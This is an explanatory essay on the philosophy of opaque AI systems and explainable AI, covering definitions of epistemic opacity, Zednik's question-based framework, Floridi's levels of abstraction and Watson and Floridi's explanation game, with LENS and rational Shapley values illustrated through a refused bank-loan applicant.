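# Philosophy of technology and philosophy of information as practical remedies for opaque AI systems

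## What makes an AI system opaque, and what would count as a remedy

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is opaque when the people who build it, use it or are affected by its decisions cannot explain in usable terms how it gets from its inputs to its outputs. Banks, hospitals, courts and laboratories still rely on such systems because the outputs are often useful. Computer scientists have responded with explainable AI (XAI), a research field that develops methods for explaining the outputs or workings of AI models. Philosophers of science, information and technology ask what a person needs to know about a system before relying on it, and who should answer for the system when nobody knows enough.

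Suppose a bank refuses an applicant a credit card, and the applicant asks why. The applicant is the decision subject, the person about whom the system's output helps to decide. The clerk sees only a score on a screen. In *Deep opacity in AI*, Müller (2025) describes a bank that may say only that "the system has decided". The clerk passes the question to the developer of the scoring model, who can print every number in the model, rerun the calculation and get the same refusal, but still cannot say what in this application led to it. Even a complete causal explanation might not satisfy the applicant. Müller argues that people who ask "why?" in such a case want a justification, a reason that somebody could defend or dispute, because the refusal may rest on an unfair criterion.

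### Written rules and learned weights

The developer's difficulty comes from how the model was made. A bank that writes its own rule might refuse anyone whose debt payments exceed 40 per cent of income. Someone chose that threshold and can defend or change it. A neural network contains no such rule. It is a mathematical function made up of many small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. Developers do not write the weights themselves. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) sets out the standard procedure. Developers start with some initial weights and supply training data, in this case past applications labelled with whether the borrower repaid. A loss function measures how far the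 network's predictions are from the labels, and a learning algorithm repeatedly changes the weights to lower the loss. Finally, the developers test the network on data not used in training.

One training step, with invented numbers, shows how little a weight explains. Suppose a model has a single weight of 0.5 and receives an input of 2, so its prediction is 1, while the correct label is 0. The squared error is 1, and its slope with respect to the weight is 4. With a step size of 0.1, the algorithm subtracts 0.4 from the weight. The weight is then 0.1, the prediction 0.2 and the squared error 0.04. The weight is now 0.1 only because that value made the error smaller. A large network has billions of weights set in this way, all adjusted together.

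Neural networks are not the only opaque models. In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) proposes testing whether a property causes opacity by adding it to a model that everyone can follow and seeing whether people can still follow it. He starts with a decision tree, a set of nested if-then questions. Anyone can follow a tree that asks first about colour and then about shape, and so puts red cylinders and blue boxes in one class and red boxes and blue cylinders in the other. No one could follow a tree with millions of such questions. Søgaard argues that size alone is therefore enough to stop an expert from saying on inspection why a model gives the outputs it does. If so, a bank that replaced its neural network with an enormous set of rules would gain little transparency.

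### A definition that names a person and a time

The definition that most of this literature starts from is older than the present generation of networks. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, was answering two philosophers who thought that computer simulation raised few new philosophical problems. He calls a process epistemically opaque relative to a person X at a time t when X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements" of it. The relevant elements are those that matter for knowing whether and why the result is right, and Humphreys leaves it to the kind of process to settle which those are. Boge and Grünke (2019), in *Computer Simulations, Machine Learning and the Laplacean Demon*, are more specific. For them a piece of information is relevant if it either justifies accepting the output for some purpose or gives insight into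 how the process leads from input to output. They also put the definition into logical notation. Without a clause about the person's nature, which they admit does no real work at this level, it reads:

$$O(p, X, t) \leftrightarrow \exists i\,[R(i, X, t) \wedge \neg K(X, i, t)]$$

At any given time, a process is opaque to an agent if and only if the agent does not know some information about the process that is relevant to them at that time.

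Humphreys also has a stronger notion, on which a process is *essentially* opaque to X when X's nature makes it impossible for X ever to know all the relevant elements. Boge and Grünke add a third level, *fundamental* opacity, which would hold for every agent at every time, and argue that neither simulation nor machine learning reaches it. Their test case is Laplace's demon, an imagined intellect with vast powers of calculation, which could work through every step of a network's training because each step follows from the program, the data and the initial weights. So the opacity of AI depends on human limits, some of which people can push back by dividing the labour or using tools they understand.

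Two consequences follow for anyone who has to deal with an opaque system. The first is that opacity is relative to a person. According to Facchini and Termine, most XAI researchers implicitly hold the opposite, a "received view" on which opacity is an intrinsic property of machine-learning systems. On Humphreys's definition, it makes no sense to call the credit model opaque without adding to whom. The applicant, the clerk and the developer each lack different knowledge, and as Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, points out, they also want different things from the model, so that even the list of relevant elements changes from one to the next. (Carlos Zednik has built a whole framework for XAI on this relativity.)

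In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, Schliesser (2026) applied the idea to large language models (LLMs), the networks behind chatbots. One reader objected that refrigerators and X-ray machines must then be opaque too, since hardly any owner knows how they work. Schliesser replied that it depends on who is responsible for what. Another reader thought the owner's ignorance was irrelevant, because experts can usually trace the defect when a bicycle part fails. The definition allows for both replies, because each puts a different person in the place of X, but in the case of the credit model, the expert does not know how it works either.

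The second consequence is that opacity concerns knowledge, which takes more than access. The developer has access to everything and may still not know how the system works. If a bank published its model's code and weights, people could inspect them without necessarily learning anything new. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford make a similar complaint about public policy, criticising the habit of equating the ability to see a system with the ability to know how it works and govern it.

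### Finding out which opacity it is

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell separated three sources of opacity in machine learning. The first is secrecy, where a company or state hides how its system works. Müller calls a closely related condition "shallow" opacity, where the institution could find out the reason for a decision but does not pass it on. The second is a lack of technical skill, since few people can read code. The third is a mismatch of scale between calculations over very many variables and the way people reason. This mismatch would remain even if the institution disclosed everything to an expert.

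Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, leaves secrecy and lack of skill aside and divides up what remains, the opacity that troubles skilled people with full access. She distinguishes three things they might know:

- **The algorithm**: the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs. Climate models lose this kind of transparency as programmers add "kludges", local fixes that make the program work but have no basis in theory.
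- **The code**: how the program carries out the algorithm. Cosmologists who computed the same function with two standard software packages found coding errors that their field had not known about.
- **The run**: what happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. Cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes, and no study of the algorithm or the code would show it.

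Creel's main claim about the three is that any of them can be present without the others. Neural networks are her clearest example. Someone with the weights and the input could trace the response of every neuron in a smaller network, and so know how the code produces the classification, without learning why the network classified the image correctly or how much each neuron contributed. Creel's examples are strong evidence against Humphreys's expectation that a step-by-step decomposition would bring an understanding of the whole.

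Boge draws a further distinction between ignorance of how a model works and ignorance of what it has learned. *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge* illustrates the second with an experiment by the physicists Chang and colleagues (2018), who had a network sort records of particle collisions into those that came from known particles and those that came from new ones. Physicists do this partly by working out the masses of short-lived particles that appear along the way. When the experimenters statistically erased the mass information from the data, the network failed, so it had evidently been extracting that information without being told to. The experiment worked because physicists already had a good idea of what there was to find, and without a list of candidates they would not have known what to erase.

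Updates create a kind of opacity that these classifications leave out. Humphreys defines opacity relative to a time, and a person who understood the model in March may not understand the one that replaced it in April. Müller notes that the patterns in a learning system change when new data or feedback arrives. The size of the change is hard to predict. Stein and Raidl argue that training is sensitive to both the initial weights and the data, so small differences at the start can grow into large ones. According to Søgaard, the order of the data also matters, because two identical copies of a network that receive the same data in different orders will learn from different examples in it. The evidence about commercial products is more anecdotal. A commenter on Schliesser's post who works in operations research complained that changes to the training of LLM products, or to the software around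 them, can significantly alter results without warning to users.

For the refused applicant, each diagnosis leads somewhere different.

| What lies behind the refusal | What is opaque | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The bank knows that a short credit history was decisive and keeps quiet | Nothing, to the bank | Disclosure, under pressure if necessary |
| The bank sends a technical document that the applicant cannot read | The document, to the applicant | A plain account, or an adviser on the applicant's side |
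| The developer can trace the calculation but cannot summarise it | The algorithm | An explanation method, or a much smaller model |
| A software function silently treats a blank field as a zero | The code | Review, and comparison with a second program |
| The file contained another person's debts | The run | A check of the stored inputs, then a new decision |
| The model has picked up a stand-in for the applicant's neighbourhood | What the model has learned | Tests that remove the suspected information and measure the effect |
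| The bank has replaced the model since the refusal | The earlier version | An archive of old models and their data |

A wrong diagnosis can do harm. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant because the file contains another person's debts, then runs an explanation method on the model. The method may correctly show that high debt led to the refusal. The applicant then has an accurate explanation of a decision the bank should never have made, and may be less inclined to contest it.

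### Measuring instruments were opaque already

None of this would be very new if people had always worked with devices they only partly understood. Humphreys notes that philosophers of science have long disputed whether the user of an instrument must know what happens between input and output to trust the display. The philosopher Andreas Kaminski has argued, roughly, that instruments differ from computations because an engineer could in principle inspect every part of a device. Boge and Grünke think this is only partly right.

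Their argument, as Boge summarises it, starts from the point that even manufacturers usually have only limited knowledge of how their instrument behaves in detail. Much of that knowledge comes from rules of thumb, measurement and practical experience. Most instruments also combine components, often from different makers, and every interaction between components adds uncertainty. This happens even with a handful of parts, so complexity cannot fully explain the opacity. Boge and Grünke attribute it to the method of measurement itself. They support this with a case study from high-energy physics, where the interpretation of results depends on such uncertainties and researchers keep re-evaluating them and reducing them where they can.

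Machine learning seems to resemble the use of instruments in several respects. Developers adopt many algorithms because the algorithms did well on benchmarks or simply work. Units that someone might understand individually become hard to follow once they interact, even in fairly small networks. Standard software libraries approximate many mathematical functions with methods that users normally never see. If the comparison is sound, people who must rely on a model can borrow the methods of long-time instrument users by testing components individually and together and keeping track of known errors.

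The loan case shows a limit to the comparison with scientific instruments, however. A physicist can often check an instrument against a quantity known from elsewhere. A bank learns whether the applicants it accepted repay their debts, but ordinarily never learns whether those it refused would have repaid. It therefore has no outcomes against which to check its refusals, which are the decisions applicants need checked.

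Boge, too, thinks the comparison leaves something out. He holds that ordinary, essential and even fundamental opacity can all occur without AI, as can opacity that comes from a method. AI adds the question of what the machine has learned. A physics simulation begins with a model that physicists wrote, and they can test whether the program does what they intended. Boge and Grünke observe that testing a network in the same way may justify relying on its results without giving any insight into what information it took from the data. They describe an experiment by Baldi and colleagues (2014) in which deep networks, those with several layers of neurons between input and output, were trained on 2.6 million simulated collisions. Using only near-raw measurements, the networks outperformed simpler methods that also had the quantities physicists had worked out by hand, but it was less clear which relations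 produced the better performance.

It is less certain that this opacity is unique to neural networks. Søgaard notes that people commonly attribute a similar opacity to other learning methods, so Boge must either mean something subtly different or give up the claim to uniqueness. The dispute matters little in practice, because the bank has to find out what its model has learned whether or not other kinds of model are opaque in the same way.

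### Intelligibility and accountability

Three branches of philosophy supply most of the ideas for dealing with opaque AI systems. Philosophy of science studies how methods, models and instruments produce knowledge and explanations. Philosophy of information studies what information is, how people and machines process it, and how the choice of description affects what people can find out. Philosophy of technology studies how artefacts come about and how they change what people perceive, what they do and what they are responsible for.

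The principle of explicability is the best-known attempt to turn such ideas into a requirement for AI. *AI4People*, an ethical framework for AI published by Luciano Floridi and colleagues in 2018, added it to four principles from medical ethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. Explicability combines intelligibility and accountability. A system is intelligible to a person who can answer questions about why it gave an output and what it would do in other cases. Accountability requires identifiable people to explain and justify what the system does and to bear the consequences.

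A refused bank loan shows why explanation and accountability should be joined. Learning that a mistaken debt record caused the refusal does little for the applicant if no one at the bank has the duty or the power to correct it. A manager who signs every refusal but understands the model no better than the clerk does can be held responsible, but still can't give the applicant reasons. Müller leaves open how far the demand for explicability should go, given that people are not very good at explaining their own decisions. He also observes that in practice nobody asks for full transparency. People ask for more justification as the stakes rise, up to the strict, codified standards of courts and safety-critical work.

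A remedy for opacity either gives a particular person knowledge they need and lack, or makes somebody answerable when that knowledge cannot be obtained. Many proposals aim to do one or the other, and four questions help to judge them.

A remedy for opacity helps an organization such as a bank only if people can carry it out in practice on a real system. Humphreys once suggested that a computation would become transparent if someone slowed it down until a person could examine each step. Creel answers that for a long or complex program, this examination could take longer than a human life.

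A proposed remedy for opacity should measurably improve understanding, decisions or redress. It can improve one of these without improving the others, and people may be satisfied with it even if it improves none. An applicant may find the explanation for a refusal convincing but be no better able to predict what would change the outcome, or may understand the refusal perfectly but have no way to get it reversed. Evaluators therefore need to measure the particular benefit that the proposal promises.

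A remedy for opacity should be testable, so that someone would notice if it were wrong. If a bank blames a loan refusal on a short credit history, some test of the model should be able to show that the bank is mistaken. An explanation that no test result could contradict would sound equally good whether the model was fair or unfair.

The last question, and the hardest on philosophers, is whether their idea achieved anything that engineering or law would not have achieved anyway. The simulation software of ATLAS, a large particle-physics experiment at CERN near Geneva, shows how much can be done without philosophers. Boge and Grünke report that it had about 250,000 lines of code with some 70,000 lines of comments, and that one set of tests ran every day. The physicists did this to get reliable results, and the philosophers described it afterwards. A philosophical idea should be credited as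 a remedy only if it changed what somebody built, measured or required. By that standard, Humphreys's definition gets no credit when a bank archives its old models because a regulator requires it, even though the definition explains very well what the archive is for.

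## Deciding what to explain, to whom and in what terms

The applicant, the clerk and the developer each lack different knowledge about the credit model, so someone has to decide whose question an explanation should answer, and in what vocabulary, before anyone runs an explanation method. Philosophers have proposed two fairly detailed ways to do this. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, sorts people by role and matches each role with a kind of question. Watson and Floridi, in *The Explanation Game*, start from one person with a decision to make and score explanations partly by how much they help that person decide.

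### Four questions about one system

Zednik takes the questions from David Marr, whose 1982 book on vision still influences cognitive science. Marr distinguished three levels at which a researcher can analyse any system that processes information. The researcher asks what the system does and why at the computational level; how it does it, step by step, at the algorithmic level; and where in the physical machinery the steps take place at the implementational level. Someone can know a great deal at one level and still be ignorant at another. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, recall Marr's example of bird flight. Studying feathers alone would not explain it, because their structure makes sense only to someone who knows some aerodynamics.

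In Zednik's framework, saying *what* the credit model does means stating which risk score it produces for each combination of inputs, such as income, date of birth and home address. Saying *why* means identifying the regularity in the outside world that the model has picked up, for instance that people with low incomes have repaid less often. Knowing what a model does may not reveal why, as an old and probably apocryphal story shows. A neural network learned to label pictures of tanks correctly as friendly or enemy, but it did so by detecting the weather, because the photographers had taken all the friendly pictures in sunshine and all the enemy ones under cloud.

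*How*-questions concern the intermediate steps. Zednik imagines a credit model that combines its inputs into categories resembling character traits, such as "persevering" or "foolhardy". The model might classify an applicant who once fell for a Ponzi scheme as foolhardy, even if the applicant looks unremarkable to a bank employee. A developer who wants to change that outcome has to find the category first. *Where*-questions concern the hardware, and they matter to engineers who use chips built for neural networks and to investigators who need to recover data from a crashed self-driving car. Applicants may also want to know which country a bank processes their records in.

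Each question calls for different techniques. An input heatmap marks the parts of an input that contributed most to the output, such as the pixels that led a network to classify a digit as a 2. LIME and LORE approximate a complicated model for inputs close to a single case, LIME with a weighted sum and LORE with a few if-then rules. Researchers can also look inside a network for feature detectors, which are units or small groups of units that respond reliably to one feature and little else, and that affect the output. Or they can train a diagnostic classifier, a second network trained to predict some piece of information from the first one's internal activity.

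The roles in the table come from Tomsett and colleagues (2018), who also used a loan model as their example.

| Person and role | Question | Example | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk who enters the data (operator) | What | Could a badly formatted date of birth have raised the score? | Input heatmaps |
| Loan officer who decides (executor) | Why | What does a score of 0.794 indicate about this applicant? | Input heatmaps, LIME, LORE |
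| Applicant (decision subject) | Why | Did a low income lead to the refusal? | Input heatmaps, LIME, LORE |
| Past borrower whose records trained the model (data subject) | Why, sometimes where | Which of my personal details does the system use, and in which country? | Input heatmaps, LIME, LORE; for storage, the bank's own records |
| Regulator (examiner) | Why, sometimes how or where | Has the model learned to treat a foreign birthplace as a risk? | Input heatmaps, LIME, LORE; feature detectors and diagnostic classifiers |
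| Developer (creator) | How and where | Which learned category produces the high score? | Feature detectors, diagnostic classifiers |

Techniques for answering how-questions have had some success in experiments. Bau and colleagues (2018) studied networks that generate pictures of churches, found the units that responded to trees, and removed the trees by switching those units off. Hupkes and colleagues (2018) used diagnostic classifiers on networks that had learned to evaluate nested sums such as 5−((2−3)+7). A network that works out the innermost bracket first should hold the value −1 after reading the 3. One that keeps a running total, changing signs to account for the brackets, should hold 5−2+3 = 6. The networks' activity fitted the running total better.

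Both methods depend on what people can recognise. A feature detector is informative only if someone can name the feature, and a diagnostic classifier can test only strategies that someone has already thought of. The physicists who erased mass information from collision data faced the same limit. Zednik accepts this limit and suggests that some systems may be explainable only in mathematical terms that laypeople cannot follow. An applicant might then have to rely on an expert witness, as people already do in court.

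A refused applicant who asks "why" may be told, "The model has learned that people from your district repay less often." That answer is complete in Zednik's sense, but it doesn't give the justification that Müller thinks such people want. Kasirzadeh (2021) objects in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* that a framework that considers only what people need to know omits the social and ethical values by which they judge an explanation, and that the six roles omit ethicists, policy-makers and social scientists. In Kasirzadeh's example, an algorithm rejects Nora's job application. Nora might ask who was missing from the training data, or why the designers represented her by these features and not others. Most explanation methods explain only how the finished model treats the features it has. A bank can use the table to avoid giving applicants answers meant for developers, but somebody still has to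 judge whether living in a certain district is an acceptable ground for refusal.

### Choosing the variables

The roles are also coarse. Two applicants may differ in background knowledge and preferences, and Zednik deliberately leaves such differences aside. Sokol and Flach make them central by defining explainability as existing only where a particular audience comes to understand something, which depends on what that audience already knows. Two applicants who both ask "why?" may need answers in different terms, and Marr's levels don't help to choose those terms.

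Floridi's method of levels of abstraction is meant for this choice. It comes from computer science, where programmers describe the same system in more or less detail. The basic unit is an observable, which is a variable with a fixed range of possible values (its type) and a statement of what it stands for. For example, "monthly income after tax" is an observable whose value can be any non-negative number of euros, and "income band" is an observable whose value can be low, middle or high. A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables. Floridi adds predicates that restrict how the observables may behave, such as a rule that nobody has been employed for longer than they have been alive.

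One loan application then has many correct descriptions. An applicant might use income band, existing debt and the bank's decision. A developer might use several hundred encoded inputs and the activity of every neuron, and a regulator might use ethnic group, neighbourhood and approval rate. *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) opens with a passage about what it takes to know wine. A taster describes a bottle by sweetness and acidity, a buyer by vintage and price, and both are correct. Floridi calls a collection of levels a gradient of abstractions. Its levels can be nested, with each adding detail to the one above, as when exact income replaces income band. They can also be disjoint, with no observables in common, like the taster's and the buyer's.

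Marr's three levels are the same for every system, whereas Floridi's method has no fixed number of levels, and whoever describes the system has to choose one that suits the purpose. The two schemes can be used together. A developer who asks how the credit model works is asking a question at Marr's algorithmic level, but can answer it at different levels in Floridi's sense, describing the intermediate steps as the activity of single neurons or as learned categories like "foolhardy".

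The choice matters because an explanation can cite only the variables that belong to its level. If a bank explains its refusals in terms of income, debt and credit history, it cannot report racial discrimination at that level, however accurate its statements are. The method requires the bank to state its variables, so a critic can at least see that race is missing, but it does not require the bank to add race.

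### The explanation game

Watson and Floridi make the choice of level one step in a larger procedure. They imagine a game with two players, Alice and Bob. Alice wants to know why a model made a certain prediction. Bob wants only to help her, has the relevant data and can query the model as often as he likes. He succeeds when Alice can correctly predict what the model would do in similar cases. She should then be able to answer what the philosopher James Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions".

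Bob could give Alice a perfectly accurate explanation by handing her the model itself, but if it is an image classifier with a hundred layers and a million parameters in each, she would learn nothing from it. His explanation must therefore also be simple. Even an accurate and simple explanation is not enough if it has nothing to do with why Alice asked.

Alice therefore starts by telling Bob what she needs. Suppose she is testing a program that reads handwritten digits, and it has read a 1 as a 7. She specifies:

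- **a contrast**: she wants to know why the program chose 7 rather than 1. That the figure has no closed loops explains why the program did not choose 8, which is no use to her.
- **a level of abstraction**: she would like to hear about curves and edges, not pixels.
- **her choices**: she can put the program into service or hold it back.
- **her hypotheses**: she suspects that the program confuses the two digits when a 7 has no horizontal bar, and she gives this and every rival hypothesis a probability.
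- **her utilities**: she puts a number on how good or bad each choice would be under each hypothesis.

A round of the game then runs as follows.

1. Bob translates the model's inputs and outputs to Alice's level. Pixels become strokes, and the ten possible digits become a yes-or-no variable, "read as 1" or "not read as 1".
2. If Alice cares about something that is not an input, Bob trains an extra model to estimate it. He might estimate race from postcode, for example.
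3. Bob queries the original model many times and translates the results, which gives him a training set in Alice's terms.
4. He fits a simpler model to this set, such as a weighted sum or a list of if-then rules. He may give more weight to cases close to the one Alice asked about.
5. Alice asks what Bob's model would predict after various interventions, such as adding a horizontal bar. Bob gives her the prediction and tells her how often his model errs.
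6. After many such questions, Alice has her own model of how Bob's model behaves.
7. She updates the probabilities of her hypotheses and works out which of her choices is now best.

The players can repeat this with a different simple model, a different translation or a new level. Each explanation gets three scores. Write *f* for the original model, *g* for Bob's and *h* for Alice's. Leaving out the translation between levels, the scores over *n* test cases are:

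$$\text{inaccuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(g(x_i), f(x_i)\big)$$

$$\text{complexity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(h(x_i), g(x_i)\big)$$

$$\text{relevance} = \max_{a}\sum_{c} P(c \mid E)\,u(a,c)$$

*L* is the size of a mistake, for instance 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one. *E* is the evidence Alice has gained, *a* ranges over her choices, *c* ranges over her hypotheses, and *u* is her utility. Relevance is the expected utility of her best choice after she has heard the explanation.

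The game's complexity score is unusual because it depends on how many mistakes Alice makes about Bob's model. Ten rules in familiar words would count as simpler than a three-term formula that she misreads. According to the review *Unifying VXAI* (2025), researchers commonly use brevity as a stand-in for how easily people can grasp an explanation, although only tests with people can establish that.

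The scores can pull against one another, so there may be no single best explanation. Watson and Floridi look instead for the Pareto frontier, the set of explanations that Bob cannot improve on one score without making them worse on another. They argue that the game reaches this frontier with probability 1, given enough data, on three conditions:

- The families of models from which Bob and Alice choose have finite VC dimension. This is the size of the largest set of cases that a family can classify in every possible way, and a finite value means that the family cannot fit just anything.
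- Each intervention Alice asks about has an effect that Bob can determine uniquely from what he has.
- Alice has consistent preferences, maximises expected utility and updates her probabilities by Bayes's theorem.

A round takes polynomial time if every step in it does, which means that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The translation to Alice's level probably does not, because a model with *p* inputs has 2^*p* subsets of inputs that Bob might keep. For 30 inputs, that is more than a billion. He needs a way to narrow them down, and Watson and Floridi say the best way depends on the case.

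The guarantee has two limits. An explanation on the frontier can still be too inaccurate or too complicated for Alice to use. The frontier also depends on what she specified, so if she picks an unhelpful level or leaves out the true hypothesis, the players will converge on the best answers to a badly posed question.

### The bank that lends to white or wealthy applicants

Watson and Floridi illustrate relevance with a bank that grants a loan to anyone who is white or wealthy. Race, unlike wealth, is a protected characteristic where the bank operates. The bank refuses Alice, who is black and poor, and tells her the reason was her finances. To compare this with an explanation that cites race, suppose the four combinations of race and wealth are equally common among applicants.

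| Applicant | Bank's decision | "It refuses poor applicants" | "It refuses black applicants" |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, wealthy | Grants | Grants | Grants |
| White, poor | Grants | Refuses (wrong) | Grants |
| Black, wealthy | Grants | Grants | Refuses (wrong) |
| Black, poor (Alice) | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

Each explanation is right about Alice and wrong about one of the four kinds of applicant, so both have an error of 0.25. They are also equally easy to apply, so the bank can choose either one without losing accuracy or simplicity.

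Now let Alice consider suing. The numbers that follow are invented. Suing is worth +10 to her if race counted and −4 if it did not, and doing nothing is worth 0. She begins with a probability of 0.2 that race counted. The expected value of suing is then

$$0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times (-4) = -1.2,$$

so she should do nothing. Suppose Bob changes only her race in the application, the model grants the loan, and her probability that race counted rises to 0.95. Suing is now worth

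$$0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times (-4) = 9.3.$$

The explanation "your finances" gives her no reason to raise the probability, so her best choice is still worth 0. With these utilities, she should sue if the probability is above 2/7 (about 0.29). In the original example, which uses different numbers, suing is worth −0.4 after the explanation about wealth and 4.4 after the one about race.

Watson and Floridi use the term *counterfactual eclipse* for cases where a true explanation hides the one that matters to the person who asked. They point out that any bank that discriminates could use this as a loophole, as long as it can find something else wrong with the applicants it turns away. They knew of no explanation method that guarded against it.

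Bob has a better explanation than either of these: "The bank refuses applicants who are both black and poor." It is right about all four kinds of applicant and hardly any harder to follow. This makes the example less clear-cut, because asking Bob for more accuracy would have exposed the role of race without any reference to Alice's utilities. Eclipse is a greater danger with a realistic model, where a complete rule might have hundreds of conditions and somebody has to choose which ones to mention.

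Another problem is that the relevance score depends on what Alice believes after hearing the explanation, even if her belief is false. If race had played no part and Bob misled her, she would still calculate 9.3. His explanation should score lower on accuracy, but it could stay on the Pareto frontier because no accurate one would score as high on relevance. It would be safer to value the question before anyone knows the answer. If a test of whether race played a part were certain to reveal the truth, Alice would have a 0.2 chance of learning that she should sue and a 0.8 chance of learning that she should not, so the test would be worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 to her. Bob would then have a good reason to run the test without being rewarded for finding a particular result.

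### Real players and other kinds of model

A real applicant is unlikely to arrive with a list of hypotheses, a probability for each and a table of utilities. Watson and Floridi anticipate this objection and reply that idealizations such as frictionless planes have been useful in physics, that players can start with vague inputs and refine them each round, and that "Alice" may be a team of people with software. This is a fair answer for a regulator or a law firm, but it helps less with someone who has been refused a credit card and has only an afternoon to spend on the matter.

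However, some of the inputs could be collected on an ordinary complaint form. A bank could ask applicants what outcome they had expected, which of their circumstances they think may have affected the decision, and what they are considering doing next. Someone who ticks "complain about discrimination" needs a different explanation from someone who ticks "apply again", and staff could choose between the two without calculating utilities.

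Hypotheses are harder to collect than aims. Alice can't discover that race affected the decision unless she, or someone on her behalf, thinks to ask. By Bayes's theorem, a hypothesis she gives a probability of 0 stays at 0 whatever Bob shows her. The same difficulty arises with the level of abstraction. Under the rules, Alice chooses it, but an applicant who has never seen the model does not know the options. In practice Bob would probably suggest some.

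Bob would then need to be as loyal as the game assumes, but for a loan, the only people with free access to the model work for the bank. The game also assumes that no trade secrets obstruct him. Watson and Floridi support independent auditors who could inspect code under non-disclosure agreements. They leave to future work a version in which Bob and a rival, Carol, offer Alice explanations that serve opposing interests. That adversarial version seems closer to a real dispute with a bank.

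The game also requires a certain kind of model. Watson and Floridi consider only supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples, and describe such models as complete, precise and forthcoming. A complete model's output depends only on its inputs. A precise model always gives the same output for the same input. A forthcoming model returns an output for any well-formed query, usually quickly and with few resources. A credit-scoring model meets this description if the bank lets Bob use it.

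The game is poorly suited to large language models and to agents, systems in which a language model carries out a task over many steps. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so one prompt can produce several different answers. The game still works if the results settle down over repeated runs, but Bob then needs many runs for each of Alice's questions. An agent's behaviour also depends on the files, web pages and messages it comes across, and Bob may be unable to list these, let alone hold them constant while he changes one thing. Repeating a long task costs money, and some actions, such as sending a payment, cannot be repeated harmlessly. The contrast is also difficult to state when the output is a page of text. Bob could narrow the question to a single yes-or-no step, such as whether the agent approved an invoice, and rerun that step in a saved copy of its surroundings,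 but his explanation and any guarantee would cover only that step.

### The parts that exist as software

According to Watson and Floridi, no method in use when they wrote literally implemented the game. Watson went on to build programs that cover parts of it. His doctoral thesis, *Explaining Black Box Algorithms* (Watson, 2021), presents the game in its theoretical chapter and then introduces two new algorithms, one of which adapts explanations to a person's preferences and beliefs.

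A program called LENS handles the contrast, the level of abstraction and a simple form of preference. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, define two measures for any factor *c*, such as "the applicant is white", and any outcome *y*:

$$PS(c,y) = P(\text{outcome is } y \mid c \text{ holds})$$

$$PN(c,y) = P(c \text{ holds} \mid \text{outcome is } y)$$

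*PS* is the probability that the factor is sufficient for the outcome, and *PN* is the probability that it is necessary. The user sets a threshold for *PS*, such as 0.9, and states which factors are preferable to others, for instance those with fewer conditions. LENS then lists every factor that passes the threshold, unless a preferable factor also passes.

If the discriminating bank has equal numbers of the four kinds of applicant, being black is sufficient for refusal with a probability of only 0.5, and so is being poor. Being both is sufficient with a probability of 1, so LENS would report the combination. For approvals, it would list two factors, being white and being wealthy, each of which guarantees a loan. Alice would see race in either list without having told anyone her utilities. For a small model, then, listing all the minimal sufficient factors may be a more practical way to guard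 against eclipse than scoring relevance.

Watson and colleagues compared LENS with existing tools on public datasets. On German credit records and spam emails, LENS found sets of features with higher sufficiency than sets of the same size chosen by SHAP, a popular program that scores how much each input contributed to a prediction. Anchors, a program that finds rules, fell below a threshold of 0.9 in 14 of 100 credit cases, while LENS always met it. These results are less impressive than they look because LENS is designed to search for sufficiency. The comparisons did not measure whether people understood the explanations better.

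LENS goes through every combination of features, which is impractical for images or long texts. Watson and colleagues avoided this problem for the emails by moving to a higher level of abstraction. They treated each message as about ten components, such as sender, subject line and first sentence, and searched for the components that would have to change for the filter to let the message through. They think explanation methods of this type are unlikely to help much if nobody can find such a compact and intelligible description of the data.

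*Rational Shapley Values* (Watson, 2021) brings utilities and beliefs into the calculation. A Shapley value, an idea from game theory, is a feature's average contribution to a prediction when it is added to each possible combination of other features. The contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, which in SHAP is normally the average prediction for the whole dataset. Watson instead lets the person's aims determine the baseline. The program tries several comparison groups and keeps the one whose results lead to the highest expected utility.

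In one example, a model gives a fictional loan applicant called Ruth a 0.73 probability of success, just below the bank's threshold of 0.74. The average for the dataset is 0.70, so standard Shapley values would explain why Ruth did slightly better than average, but she wants to know why she was unsuccessful. She would rather change the terms of the loan than save more, because she is in a hurry to buy a house. Compared with successful applicants of similar background, the size of her loan slightly helped her and the long repayment period hurt her. Her age hurt her more, but she can't change that. She could apply again with a shorter repayment period.

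In another example, two fictional patients, Bert and Ernie, have identical medical records and a high predicted risk from diabetes. Bert refuses to give up bread and pasta, and Ernie refuses to give up meat. The program compares each with a different group, so it gives the most weight to body mass index for Bert and to blood pressure for Ernie. The explanations point to a low-fat diet for Bert and a low-carbohydrate diet for Ernie.

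The problem with the relevance score also appears in Watson's example about COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Watson trained a model to imitate COMPAS and imagined a young black defendant deciding whether to sue its makers for racial bias. Standard and rational Shapley values both favoured suing. Watson prefers the rational ones because they make bias more probable and so raise the lawsuit's expected reward, which means that an explanation gets credit for making a lawsuit look promising.

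Watson considers the objection that users could try one comparison group after another until they find the result they hoped for. Watson replies that a suitable group may not exist, that small groups give unstable estimates, which a proper test should detect, and that users who must state their choices openly will find it harder to cheat. These replies reasonably address the danger of a biased user. But the program itself searches for the group with the highest expected reward, so even an honest user needs a separate check that the result is true of the model.

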